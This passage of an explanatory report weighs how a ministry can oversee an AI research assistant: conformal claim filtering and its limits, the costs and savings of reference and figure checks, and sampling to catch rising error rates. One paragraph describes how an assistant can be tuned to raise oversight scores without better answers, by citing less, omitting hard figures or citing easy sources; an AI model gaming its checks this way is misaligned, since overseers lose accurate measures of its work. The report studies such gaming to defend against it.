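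The guarantee also failed when the calibration data did not match actual use. When Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the share of answers with only true claims could fall below the promised level, most clearly on mathematics. That share also dropped sharply when they replaced 10, 25 or 50 percent of the true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims of the same kind to the calibration set restored the promised level but left many more answers empty, because the scoring programs could not tell the plausible false claims from true ones and the threshold had to remove both.

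An organisation that used conformal filtering would therefore have to recalibrate it whenever the model or the mix of questions changed. Using a small scoring program would reduce the computation this takes. Chen and colleagues found that a small entailment model did as well as or better than large language models at scoring, with less than a hundredth of the computation. Larger language models were not reliably better at scoring than smaller ones.

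The guarantee is also an average over all questions, because the standard method applies one threshold to every question. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the guarantee may not hold evenly across topics, and describes an extension by Cherian and colleagues that addresses this. For example, a legal assistant could meet a 90 percent guarantee overall with 98 percent on a well-known law and 82 percent on a less-known one. A lawyer who works only on the second law would then get 82 percent, not the guaranteed 90.

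*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a different problem with the original method, which judges each claim on its own. That is reasonable for a biography, but not for an argument in which later steps depend on earlier ones. If the filter deletes the step that established last year's total, it may still keep the growth rate calculated from that total, leaving readers unable to see where the rate came from.

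The main drawback for the ministry is that the guarantee counts all false claims equally. An answer fails if it contains either a wrong figure or an invented study, although the ministry estimates that an invented study costs four times as much. Filtering is most useful where a missing claim does little harm and nobody has time to read the answer before it goes out.

### Objections to setting oversight by metrics

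The 200-euro cost of a missed fabrication is a guess, and multiplying guesses can make the result look more certain than it is. But the decisions in the example don't require exact costs. Looking up references is worthwhile if a missed fabrication costs more than about 5 euros, and recomputing figures is worthwhile if a wrong figure costs more than about 10. An analyst who is unsure whether a missed fabrication costs 100 euros or 1,000 can still be confident that references are worth looking up.

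The same method works for uncertain rates. At a cost of 200 euros, looking up references is worthwhile if even one answer in 3,800 contains a fabrication, so finding none in a test of 300 answers would not be a reason to stop. If the decision changes within the plausible range of costs or rates, the range is more informative than any single result. The Government Analysis Function recommends a matrix with broad levels of likelihood and effect, which avoids false precision but can't show whether a 4-euro check is worth it.

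Some harms, such as a wrongful refusal of asylum, are hard to express in money. For these, it makes more sense to decide first which errors are unacceptable, and then use the error rates to find the cheapest set of checks that makes those errors rare enough.

A more serious worry is that suppliers will try to improve any score that determines how closely people supervise their systems, even if the answers get no better. A supplier can reduce fabricated references by citing less, improve numerical accuracy by leaving out difficult figures, and raise the support score by citing simple blog posts instead of long official reports. Separate measures make some of these tricks easier to see. For example, an assistant that cites less will have more unsupported claims. But leaving out figures lowers none of the four scores, so the buyer also needs a measure of omissions.

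It also helps if the buyer draws new questions for each test and keeps them secret, and if someone other than the supplier scores the answers. In its own work, the Government Analysis Function similarly requires the person who assures an analysis to be independent of the person who produced it. These precautions reduce the problem but don't remove it, because a supplier will still learn over time what the buyer tends to ask.

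Rates also go out of date when the model or the questions change. Chen and colleagues found that a change of model was enough to break a formal guarantee. The ministry should therefore repeat its test after each update. It can also try the new version on a small share of questions first, while the old version answers the rest, as Răduță and colleagues suggest.

A random sample takes longer to reveal a change in a rare fault than in a common one. If the assistant gives 2,000 answers a week and people check 5 percent of them, they see 400 in four weeks. If the rate of wrong figures doubled from 6 to 12 percent, they would expect to find about 48 instead of 24, which is hard to mistake for chance. If fabrications doubled from 1 to 2 percent, they would expect eight instead of four, which could still be chance. The automatic lookup would show the increase in fabrications far sooner because it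 covers all 8,000 answers from those four weeks, so a check that can be run on every answer also serves as a measurement.

The worked example allows only one fault per answer, but real faults often occur together. An invented study usually comes with an invented figure, and adding up the losses for both would count the same answer twice. Overlap also reduces what a second check can save. If every fabrication in the example came with one of the wrong figures, whoever dealt with the fabrication would probably correct the figure too, and recomputing would save about 2.0 euros instead of 2.4. That is still four times the cost of recomputing, so the check would remain worthwhile, but one that was only just worthwhile might not. The solution is to estimate a cost for each common combination of faults and calculate what each check saves after the cheaper ones have run.

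Measuring also costs money. If specialists charge 10 euros to judge one answer on all four measures, a test of 300 answers costs 3,000 euros. The test's value depends on what the ministry would have done without it. Looking up references is so cheap that the ministry should do it in any case. But if the ministry would otherwise have paid people to read every source, the test saves 2.7 euros per answer and recovers its cost after about 1,100 answers.

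An office that asks an assistant 200 questions a year would never recover that cost. It would do better to skip the measurement, run the automatic checks, and have someone read the sources behind the few answers that decisions depend on.
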